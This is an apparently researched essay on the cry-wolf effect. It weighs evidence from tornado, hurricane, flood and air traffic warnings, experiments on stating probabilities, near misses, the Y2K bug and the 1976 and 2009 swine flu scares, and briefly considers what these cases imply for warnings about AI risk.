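For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned residents of 17 counties within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. They completed 804 interviews between 2008 and 2010. The higher a county's actual false alarm ratio, the less likely its residents were to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

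Yet residents had little idea how often warnings were false alarms. Asked to rate the frequency from 1 to 10, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action, and the official ratio did not predict their ratings once Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other factors. If people were ignoring warnings because they had noticed too many false alarms, both links should have appeared.

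Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people ignore tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, participants thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the actual average for their counties was 87% to 88%. About 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The actual percentage of false alarms in a county did not predict whether participants said they had acted on a past warning.

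People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. One possible reason is that people who follow warnings closely both take shelter more and notice more false alarms. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to report taking action. 57.9% of participants said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38.3% said false alarms would make them second-guess future warnings. Participants mostly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and no angrier than during the warning.

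### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. In the first pair of surveys by Lim and colleagues, a ten-point rise in the actual false-alarm ratio went with about 6% higher odds of taking action, with a margin of error from 3% lower to 15% higher. The 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues estimated is outside that range.

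The interview study's design could have produced its result. Everyone in a county shares the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 different values of it. Some counties had just had a violent tornado and others had had none, but the analysis did not adjust for the strength of the storm. Trainor and colleagues also included the year of the event when they calculated the ratio, so a county whose latest warning was false would have had a higher ratio, and its residents may also have seen less reason to shelter. Only 11% of the sampled households took part.

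The online surveys have different problems. Participants had to recall how they had responded to a warning that might have been years earlier, and people tend to remember acting more sensibly than they did. "Action" included collecting supplies as well as taking shelter. Both studies also questioned only survivors. If false alarms lead a small minority to stay upstairs and some of them die, the effect could appear in casualty records but barely change survey results.

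The official ratio is a poor measure of what people experience, because nobody announces that a tornado warning was false. In a student paper, another researcher named Barnes reports that only 31.6% of the false tornado warnings issued between 2000 and 2004 came on days when the local forecast office had no confirmed tornado anywhere in its area. On the other days, a family that sheltered unnecessarily could see news of a tornado in a nearby county, and would probably think the warning had been justified.

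The public also defines false alarms in different ways. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41.1% described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, and 35.2% described a warning issued without good cause. A few described a siren test, and 2.3% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. People who see a false alarm as a reasonable prediction that failed have less reason to distrust the next warning than people who think the forecaster issued it without good cause.

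Other research suggests a cry-wolf effect. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future tornadoes. After a tornado killed 158 people in 2011 in Joplin, Missouri, where sirens sounded often, the agency found that most residents had waited for further confirmation before sheltering. A modest effect therefore seems likely in some places, but its size is very uncertain.

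Forecasters still have to decide how cautious to be. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75% to 58%. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are unsure to issue the warning. On the evidence so far, a three-point drop in the false alarm ratio doesn't seem worth missing so many more tornadoes.

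### Hurricanes, floods and air traffic control

In 1996, officials ordered people on the Carolina coast to evacuate before Hurricane Bertha in July and again before Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents and found that the repeated evacuations had not made them less willing to leave in future. According to Barnes, residents said they would weigh the official order alongside their own circumstances and several sources of weather information.

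False alarms are less likely to damage trust when the hazard is a hurricane. People can follow a storm for days before it reaches land, so they have time to check the warning themselves. South Carolinians could also see that both storms were real and had struck their neighbours. They had only two false alarms, both in one summer, which is few compared with a decade of false alarms from tornado sirens.

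Barnes's own survey covered 419 residents of Denver floodplains. About 78% wanted more flash flood warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77% disagreed that one or two false alarms would reduce their confidence. The survey had a 16.5% response rate and asked about imagined events, and Barnes cautions that people may behave differently from how they answered.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined records of 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Often they had already redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. This fits the finding by Manzey and colleagues that people cope well with unreliable alarms they can check, since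 controllers have their own radar screens.

Trust fell much further in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state. In July 2020 a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off the sirens, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. The mayor, Jim Ribail, told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The director of the senior centre, however, said the experience had left the centre better prepared.

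Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, states that a single false alarm usually does not make people less responsive to later warnings if they understand why it happened. Carnation's experience suggests that the cause matters too. Residents there knew that faulty equipment and human error were to blame, which gave them good reason to doubt the next siren. A forecaster who can explain that a real storm changed course has a much better chance of keeping the public's trust.

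### Telling people the odds

Most warnings include advice but not the probability of harm. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether adding that probability helps. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting used up resources, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a computerised decision aid, which sometimes recommended salting on nights that turned out too warm for ice. The rate of these false alarms varied between groups.

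Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, as the cry-wolf effect would predict, but so did very low ones. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect participants' decisions or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

The result for very low rates is understandable if we consider when a town should salt its roads. Suppose that salting costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs $6,000. The town should then salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. If the chance is one in four, salting is the right decision, even though it will prove unnecessary three times out of four. An adviser who almost never gives a false alarm must be keeping quiet on many such nights, and the roads will ice over on some of them.

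Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared giving people probabilities with giving them plain recommendations. In each of 100 rounds, students at an American university could risk losing 100 tokens or pay a fixed price to avoid the risk. The chance of the loss changed between rounds and averaged 50%. Some groups saw the exact probability for each round, some saw only advice to pay or take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither. The advice always recommended the option that would cost less on average.

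When protection cost 75 tokens, a student who knew only the average chance of a loss should have taken the risk, because the expected loss was 50 tokens. Paying made sense only in rounds where the chance of a loss was above 75%. Following an alarm in this game therefore meant departing from the usual choice, much like obeying an order to evacuate.

| Forecast shown | Took the risk when that was best | Paid for protection when that was best |
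|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Recommendation only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Students usually followed recommendations to carry on as usual but often ignored recommendations to do something different. When protection cost only 25 tokens, students usually paid for it and were reluctant to follow recommendations to stop, so caution about money does not explain the pattern. Giving students probabilities was much more effective than giving them recommendations at getting them to act on an alarm.

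Bolton and Katok attribute part of the gap to a cry-wolf effect. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that a student would act on the next alarm by about 9% when students received only recommendations, and by about 5% when they could see the probability. However, their count of "false alarms" included every forecast that pointed to the wrong choice, even forecasts of safety before a loss, so the estimates measure how errors in general damage trust.

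A follow-up with 118 students tested whether explaining the basis for a recommendation could replace giving the probability. Some students read how the price of protection was compared with the expected loss. This explanation slightly reduced the cry-wolf effect but did not significantly improve their choices. As in the earlier study, showing the probability made students more likely to act on an alarm.

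Stating the chance of harm probably helps because people then expect some false alarms. Someone who hears that there is an 80% chance of harm has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens than someone who was simply told to leave. But the probabilities in this game were exact, and the stakes were a few dollars. The experiment did not test how people treat a probability that might itself be wrong.

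### When luck looks like safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. Some near misses are also false alarms, such as when a hurricane turns away from a town that has just evacuated. Mackie uses the term only for events that came without a warning, and notes that the public can struggle to tell near misses from false alarms.

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2011) studied how near misses affect decisions about hurricanes. In one study, people who read that luck had prevented damage in earlier storms were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In another, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage, and information about past near misses still made participants less willing to evacuate. They seemed to treat luck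 as evidence that their home could withstand a storm.

A near miss can make people more cautious if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In follow-up experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that descriptions emphasising how close the harm had come removed the false reassurance of a near miss and encouraged people to take precautions. They found the same pattern for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

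Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many launches. Because each crew came home safely, NASA managers regarded it for years as a maintenance problem, although the repeated foam loss was also evidence of danger. In 2003, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven astronauts died on re-entry.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Weather warnings are frequent and local, and people soon learn whether they were right. The average participant in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a tornado warning usually expires within an hour. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years can't be called a false alarm until the ten years have passed. Even then, people may disagree about whether the danger was imaginary or precautions removed it. Breznitz observed that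 each cancelled threat weakens the effect of the next, but AI warnings give people few clear outcomes to learn from in this way.

Other features of AI could make disbelief more likely. Dow and Cutter's evacuees could see where the hurricane had gone, and air traffic controllers could look at their screens, but most people have no way to check a claim about an advanced AI system. People spared by a hurricane can also see from the damage in a neighbouring state that the threat was real, which they could not do with a global danger. Warnings about AI come from company executives, academics and campaigners who disagree with one another, and no single agency keeps a record of how their forecasts turn out. None of the studies of tornadoes, hurricanes or air traffic tested whether false alarms about one hazard make people doubt warnings about another, which matters a great deal for AI because its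 history is so short. The swine flu scares of 1976 and 2009 are closer to AI in rarity and scale.

Research on learning from experience suggests that people could either overestimate or underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. They know about such a catastrophe only from descriptions, and people tend to give too much weight to rare dangers they learn about that way. But they also use AI tools every day without obvious harm, which may lead them to give the risk too little weight.

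Stating probabilities is also harder for AI risk. The students in Bolton and Katok's game could trust the numbers on the screen, and weather forecasters can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Specialists' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely, and there is no such record to check them against. A single confident figure could damage trust as much as a flat instruction that proves wrong, so giving a range and explaining the reasons for it is probably safer, though none of these experiments tested that. Some loss of trust after a failed warning may be reasonable, and the experiments don't settle how much.

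## Was the year 2000 computer bug a false alarm?

Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug, also called the millennium bug or Y2K, could be checked after midnight on 31 December 1999, just as a tornado warning can be checked once it expires. Very little went wrong, so the worst predictions were false alarms. But engineers had spent years repairing computers beforehand, and people still disagree about whether the danger they removed was serious or had always been small.

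### A fault in two digits

Early programmers usually stored years as two digits, so 1975 became 75. Memory was expensive, and few expected their programs to still be in use at the end of the century. The shortcut caused errors when a program compared dates on either side of 2000. For example, a program calculated a credit card's age by subtracting the year of issue from the current year. For a card issued in 1995, this gave 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. The New York Review of Books explained that a negative result could stop the program or cause a series of further errors.

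Similar mistakes had already happened. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) recounts that in 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but her birth year was recorded as "88", and subtracting 88 from 92 gave an age of 4.

Engineers could rewrite every year with four digits, which was thorough but expensive. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for reading them, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, factory machines and medical equipment, were harder to deal with because there were billions of them and their owners often didn't know which ones kept a date.

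### Forecasts and costs

In the most alarming forecasts, failures spread from one system to the next. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* describes fears that power grids, telephone networks and financial systems would fail, and that hospital computers would prescribe the wrong drugs. Some religious and survivalist groups expected civilisation to collapse.

Official forecasts in 1999 were milder. A US Senate special committee told Americans to expect "a bump in the road" and thought the worst effects would be abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, The Canberra Times reported in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

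The milder forecasts took the repair work into account. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's preparations, said in January 2000 that the world as people knew it would have ended if work had stopped two years earlier. Nobody could test that claim, because the work had continued.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on the problem. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but little evidence supports them, and the highest came from a Newsweek journalist. Some of this money also bought computers and software that organisations would have needed within a few years anyway.

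### What failed

Some failures came before the new year. In December 1999, card machines in British shops began rejecting valid credit cards because the machines looked four working days ahead and could not recognise the year 2000. Retailers said they had lost $5 million in sales.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of faults around the world after the date change, though the committee could not verify each one. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a court in Bari, Italy, lost its 1999 data. Payments of $50 million from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

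At least one failure did lasting harm. A program in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, after working correctly for a decade. According to Thomas, more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Staff discovered the error only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

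The total number of failures is unknown, since organisations had little reason to publicise them. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had found many. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad had been embarrassed to admit their problems. Some other reports overstated the failures. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the committee's list has only lesser faults at nuclear plants in those countries, the largest being a 45% loss of output at one in Ukraine.

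### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The committee judged that the spending had been necessary, and Thomas agrees that repairs prevented serious failures, but the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted. All three had taken a position before 2000. The committee had pressed the country to prepare, Thomas had led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, and Quiggin had written in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

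The best evidence for the first view comes from tests on unrepaired systems. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

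These tests establish that the fault was real and could affect important equipment. They are weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because a reactor that shuts down when its computer malfunctions has failed safely. They also give little indication of how common serious faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which about three would have malfunctioned. Kraft had to check hundreds of sound controllers to find those three, but it needed to find them because an unreliable controller could leave food undercooked.

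Quiggin relies on a comparison with countries and organisations that prepared less. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Neither country suffered serious disruption. Small businesses and schools that had prepared little also reopened in January with little trouble. Quiggin concludes that most organisations could have waited for a fault to appear and then repaired it, a policy known as "fix on failure".

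Italy did more than this account suggests. Thomas quotes estimates that Italian organisations spent $2.5 billion on the bug in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The full gap was larger, because American organisations had also spent heavily in earlier years.

It also benefited from repairs that others had paid for. When a software company corrected a program for an American bank, it could send the same correction to every other bank that used the program. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead cut the price to a few cents, so countries that started late could do the same work for far less. The committee adds that some organisations abroad set their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

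Quiggin has two replies. If safety required checking every device in detail, one country's repairs could not have made another country safe. And if inheriting repairs worked so well, Australia should have waited too. The first reply is strong against people who wanted every lift and vending machine inspected, but weak for shared software, where one correction can fix thousands of copies. As for the second, waiting could work for one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no repair tools to inherit. Australia also couldn't have known in 1996 how cheap repair would become.

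Shared repairs don't fully explain why small firms did so well, because many of them still had failures. According to the committee's list, more than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions, and surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. These firms evidently coped, which supports Quiggin's case for fixing systems only after they fail if a day's disruption does little harm. That policy would have been a bad one for the hospital screening program, because nobody noticed its mistakes at first.

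Quiggin also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999. Since no critical system had failed, he expected none to fail in 2000. This reasoning works for accounting programs, which deal with future dates, but less well for computers embedded in machines, whose clocks would not reach 2000 until midnight on 31 December 1999. Gartner expected these embedded systems in particular to fail then.

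Estimates of the danger from embedded systems fell sharply. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%. For a factory with 10,000 chips, the earlier estimate implied 200 to 300 expected failures, while the later one implied about a one in ten chance of any failure. Inspecting every chip was therefore much easier to justify in late 1998 than in December 1999.

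The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that repairs prevented some problems, though relatively minor ones, and would have supported vigorous work on critical systems. Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat, and says some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it. On the evidence, repairing large shared systems was sensible, but some checking of minor systems was an over-reaction, particularly late in 1999. Nobody has established what share of the total cost was wasted.

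Managers had an incentive to spend too much on the bug. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if the firm saved money, but could face blame or a lawsuit if anything broke. Recommending a full check was safe, because if nothing happened the check would seem to have worked. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, reacted most strongly.

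### The preparedness paradox

When precautions succeed in preventing harm, the warning looks mistaken. This preparedness paradox can discourage people from preparing again. But officials can also exploit it by claiming credit for preventing a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Both Thomas and Quiggin would have predicted a quiet day on 1 January 2000, so it cannot settle their disagreement, although it does count against anyone who expected chaos despite the repairs.

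To tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one, researchers need evidence of what would have happened without the precautions. They can study people who took none, as Quiggin did, provided those people did not benefit from the precautions of others. Tests run before repairs are useful if engineers record how much harm each fault would have done, as well as whether it occurred. Faults that slipped through also help, though the worst of them may not be typical because engineers concentrated on the systems that mattered most.

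Engineers could also have kept copies of unrepaired programs and run them past the start of 2000 to count the failures. Governments showed little interest in such work. Australia's official report on a programme that cost an estimated A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. About 25 years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

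The ozone layer is a clearer case of harm prevented. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases. The damage had begun before the cuts, so scientists could measure it and then watch the ozone layer start to recover, whereas most repairs for the computer bug came before it was due to cause harm.

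### How opinion changed

The share of Americans who expected major problems from the bug fell from 34% in December 1998 to 7% a year later, according to Gallup (1999). Over the same period, the share who had stockpiled food and water or planned to do so rose from 26% to 42%. People may have thought a few extra tins were worth buying even if they considered the danger unlikely.

Three polls asked whether the problem was serious. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports a poll taken three days before the new year, CBS News conducted another on 2 January 2000, and in January 2024 YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to look back on the problem.

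| Poll | Took the problem seriously | Thought it overblown |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | 59% called the warnings necessary precautions | 38% called them unnecessary overreactions |
| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs | 32% said the problems were not serious to begin with |
| YouGov, January 2024 | 14% recalled a serious problem, effectively managed | 68% recalled an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources |

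After the new year passed quietly, most people at first credited the repairs, and the sceptical view became dominant only later. The polls cannot show when opinion shifted or exactly how much, because their questions differed. YouGov's sceptical answer combined two claims, that the problem was exaggerated and that the work was wasteful, and some of its participants had been five years old in 1999. Even so, more participants in the YouGov poll approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

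One plausible reason for the change is that engineers did the repairs out of public view, while almost everyone could remember an uneventful New Year. If people judge by what comes to mind easily, the preparedness paradox should get stronger as memories of the work fade. None of these polls tested that explanation.

### A stock argument against later warnings

The New Zealand columnist Keith Rankin (2000) noted in *Rankin On Thursday* that within a week of the new year, some people were dismissing the bug as a conspiracy by computer consultants. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalled that self-described global warming sceptics had mostly gone along with the preparations for the bug, but began citing it as an example of needless alarm once the date had passed. The Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, began doing so on 15 January 2000.

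The comparison came up again in Britain's debate over leaving the European Union. In March 2016 Boris Johnson, a leader of the Leave campaign, told a parliamentary committee that predictions of economic uncertainty resembled "the Y2K alarmism", according to IBTimes' *Boris Johnson compares Brexit 'scaremongering' to Y2K flap in Parliament grilling* (2016). The Independent reported that he later dismissed fears about the Irish border as "pure millennium bug stuff".

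In *Project Fear is like the Millennium Bug*, the Conservative politician John Redwood (2016) compared the bug to forecasts that a vote to leave the European Union would bring a plunging pound, soaring interest rates and a recession. Britain voted to leave three days later. The pound fell by about 8% against the dollar the next day, but interest rates went down and there was no recession that year. The history of the bug did not help predict which of these forecasts would come true.

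Some people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe now make the same comparison. But engineers knew how to repair a two-digit date and when it would fail, while specialists have no comparable agreement about how to make a highly capable AI system safe or when it might become dangerous.

The claim that the bug made people less willing to believe later warnings rests on anecdote. Johnson and Redwood were already campaigning to leave the EU, and the climate sceptics Quiggin describes held their views before the date. They found the bug a useful argument, but no one has measured whether it persuaded anyone. The three polls measured people's opinions of the bug, not whether it had changed their trust in other warnings. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers would have needed to question the same people before and after the new year about an unrelated danger, such as climate change or a new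 disease.

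## Did the swine flu scares of 1976 and 2009 weaken later responses?

Influenza comes back, unlike the year 2000 bug, so we can check whether people prepared less carefully the next time. Health officials warned of a swine flu pandemic in 1976 and 2009, and both times critics accused them of over-reacting. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, France had only a small fraction of the protective masks it had owned ten years earlier. Some of those who had built up the stock blamed the ridicule that followed the 2009 warning. If they are right, the cry-wolf effect can weaken a country's defences by influencing its officials, even if the public would still heed a warning.

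### From "possible" to "will"

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. Most of the sick had an ordinary strain, but a few, including the dead man, had a virus found in pigs. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, reports 13 confirmed cases of swine flu and as many as 500 infections. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official involved, puts the infections at about 200. Investigators found no spread between people outside the base.

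They still had reason to worry. Hardly anyone under 50 had immunity to the virus, and leading specialists believed that a change this large in the flu virus always led to a pandemic. Many also expected a pandemic about every ten years. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just argued in The New York Times that they came every eleven years, a pattern he based on three dates: 1946, 1957 and 1968.

As the warning moved up through the government, it grew stronger without any new evidence.

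| Date in 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The government's vaccine advisers | Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but did not say so |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, listed with the death toll of 1918 |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
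| 24 March | President Gerald Ford | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown severity |

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each outcome had a 2% chance, the chance of both was one in 2,500. Even at 20% each, it was one in 25. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official in Washington, refused on principle to give the president a probability. When Mathews asked for one, an aide answered "unknown", and Mathews concluded that no politician could risk doing nothing.

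Mathews made his prediction in a private note to the budget director, and Ford was more careful in public. But Ford also asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child", and people could reasonably infer that he expected the disease to come. The press had already made the connection with 1918. In February, NBC illustrated its report on Fort Dix with 1918 photographs of people wearing masks.

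### Was the 1976 programme an over-reaction?

Buying the vaccine is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and that it would have been no worse than the one in 1968, which killed about 34,000 Americans by the estimates of the time. The expected toll would then have been 0.02 × 34,000, or 680 deaths. Preventing them all would have cost about $200,000 per life saved, roughly the value American road safety regulators then placed on a life. At a 20% chance, the cost falls to about $20,000. No vaccine works that well, so the real cost per life would have been higher, but the purchase still looks reasonable on all but the lowest estimates of the chance of a pandemic.

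Deciding to make the vaccine was separate from deciding to vaccinate people before the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting, since immunity took two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus across the country sooner. Kilbourne defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But Sencer had combined manufacture and vaccination in a single "go or no go" choice, so officials had not agreed when to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that planners state in advance what evidence would change their minds.

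Vaccination began on 1 October. Within days, three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after vaccination at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. A federal official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after being vaccinated. He could have told the public this before the campaign started.

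By mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Doctors had begun reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Officials estimated that vaccination raised the risk about elevenfold, to one in 105,000, or nearly 400 cases among 40 million people. They put the risk of death at one in 2 million, or about 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a more recent review, gives a similar figure of one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

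Stopping a pandemic would have easily outweighed that harm. But no pandemic came. Only one further case without a clear link to pigs, in Missouri, had turned up by the time the government halted the programme on 16 December.

The failure damaged the officials responsible. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer, and many public health workers thought Sencer was being punished for doing his job. When a mild strain known as Russian flu reached the United States a year later, Califano proposed a $15 million programme to vaccinate elderly and chronically ill people. Some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu."

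That shows some discounting by legislators, but it doesn't prove that the country became less prepared, since a small programme suited a mild virus. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, before 1976 American health officials had planned for pandemics mainly after a new virus appeared. The government drew up its first national pandemic plan in 1978, so the 1976 false alarm may even have helped the country prepare.

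### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 a new flu virus with genes from pig viruses began spreading in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued an alert on 24 April and declared a pandemic on 11 June. Early reports from Mexico made the virus look very deadly, partly because doctors there saw the severe cases and missed many mild ones. By June the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, was describing the pandemic as moderate. In July the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in Britain, which newspapers put in their headlines, but the final count was 457.

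After an inquiry, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the European Union) accused the WHO and national governments in June 2010 of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, which made it impossible to check whether they had ties to drug companies.

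Critics also accused the WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who wrote that the WHO had dropped the requirement for "widespread and severe disease". The WHO did remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from its website in May 2009, but its formal criteria for declaring a pandemic concerned how far a virus had spread and did not require it to be severe.

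An independent committee reviewed the WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the study of the 1976 scare. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it agreed with critics that the WHO had described pandemics inconsistently, had no good measure of severity and should have named its advisers. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

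Later research makes it harder to call 2009 a false alarm. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of flu never have a test. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus killed about 284,500 people in its first year (range 151,700 to 575,400). In 2013 Lone Simonsen and colleagues put deaths from respiratory causes in 2009 at 123,000 to 203,000. These totals resemble those of an ordinary flu season, but seasonal flu mostly kills older people, and Dawood and colleagues estimated that 80% of the people this virus killed were under 65.

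The WHO was right in 2009 that a pandemic was under way. Warnings of a catastrophe like 1918 did not come true, but most officials had presented one only as a possibility. Governments that bought vaccine in May or June did not yet know how severe the virus would be, so the later death toll does not show whether they overreacted.

### France's unused vaccine

France prepared on a larger scale than most countries. It ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 65 million, because health officials expected each person to need two. One dose was enough for most people, and few wanted it. The government cancelled about 50 million doses in January 2010, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Bachelot présente la note* (2010) reports that manufacturers accepted 16% of the price of the cancelled doses as compensation.

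France was left with 44.05 million doses and incinerated about 19 million of them in 2010 and 2011, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks*. The health ministry first estimated that 5.3 million people, about 8% of the population, had been willing to take the vaccine, according to the same newspaper's *L'échec de la campagne est confirmé*.

The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the cost of the campaign at €662.6 million, or about €110 per person vaccinated, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *H1N1 la gestion Bachelot épinglée par la Cour des comptes*. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had put it at €490 million to €510 million. The auditors also found that the purchase contracts had no clauses for adjusting quantities if circumstances changed, according to the same newspaper's *Un rapport accusateur sur la négociation des vaccins*.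 The lack of such clauses is a stronger criticism than the number of unused doses, because officials knew from the start that they might need fewer doses. As in America in 1976, they had made a reasonable precaution difficult to scale back.

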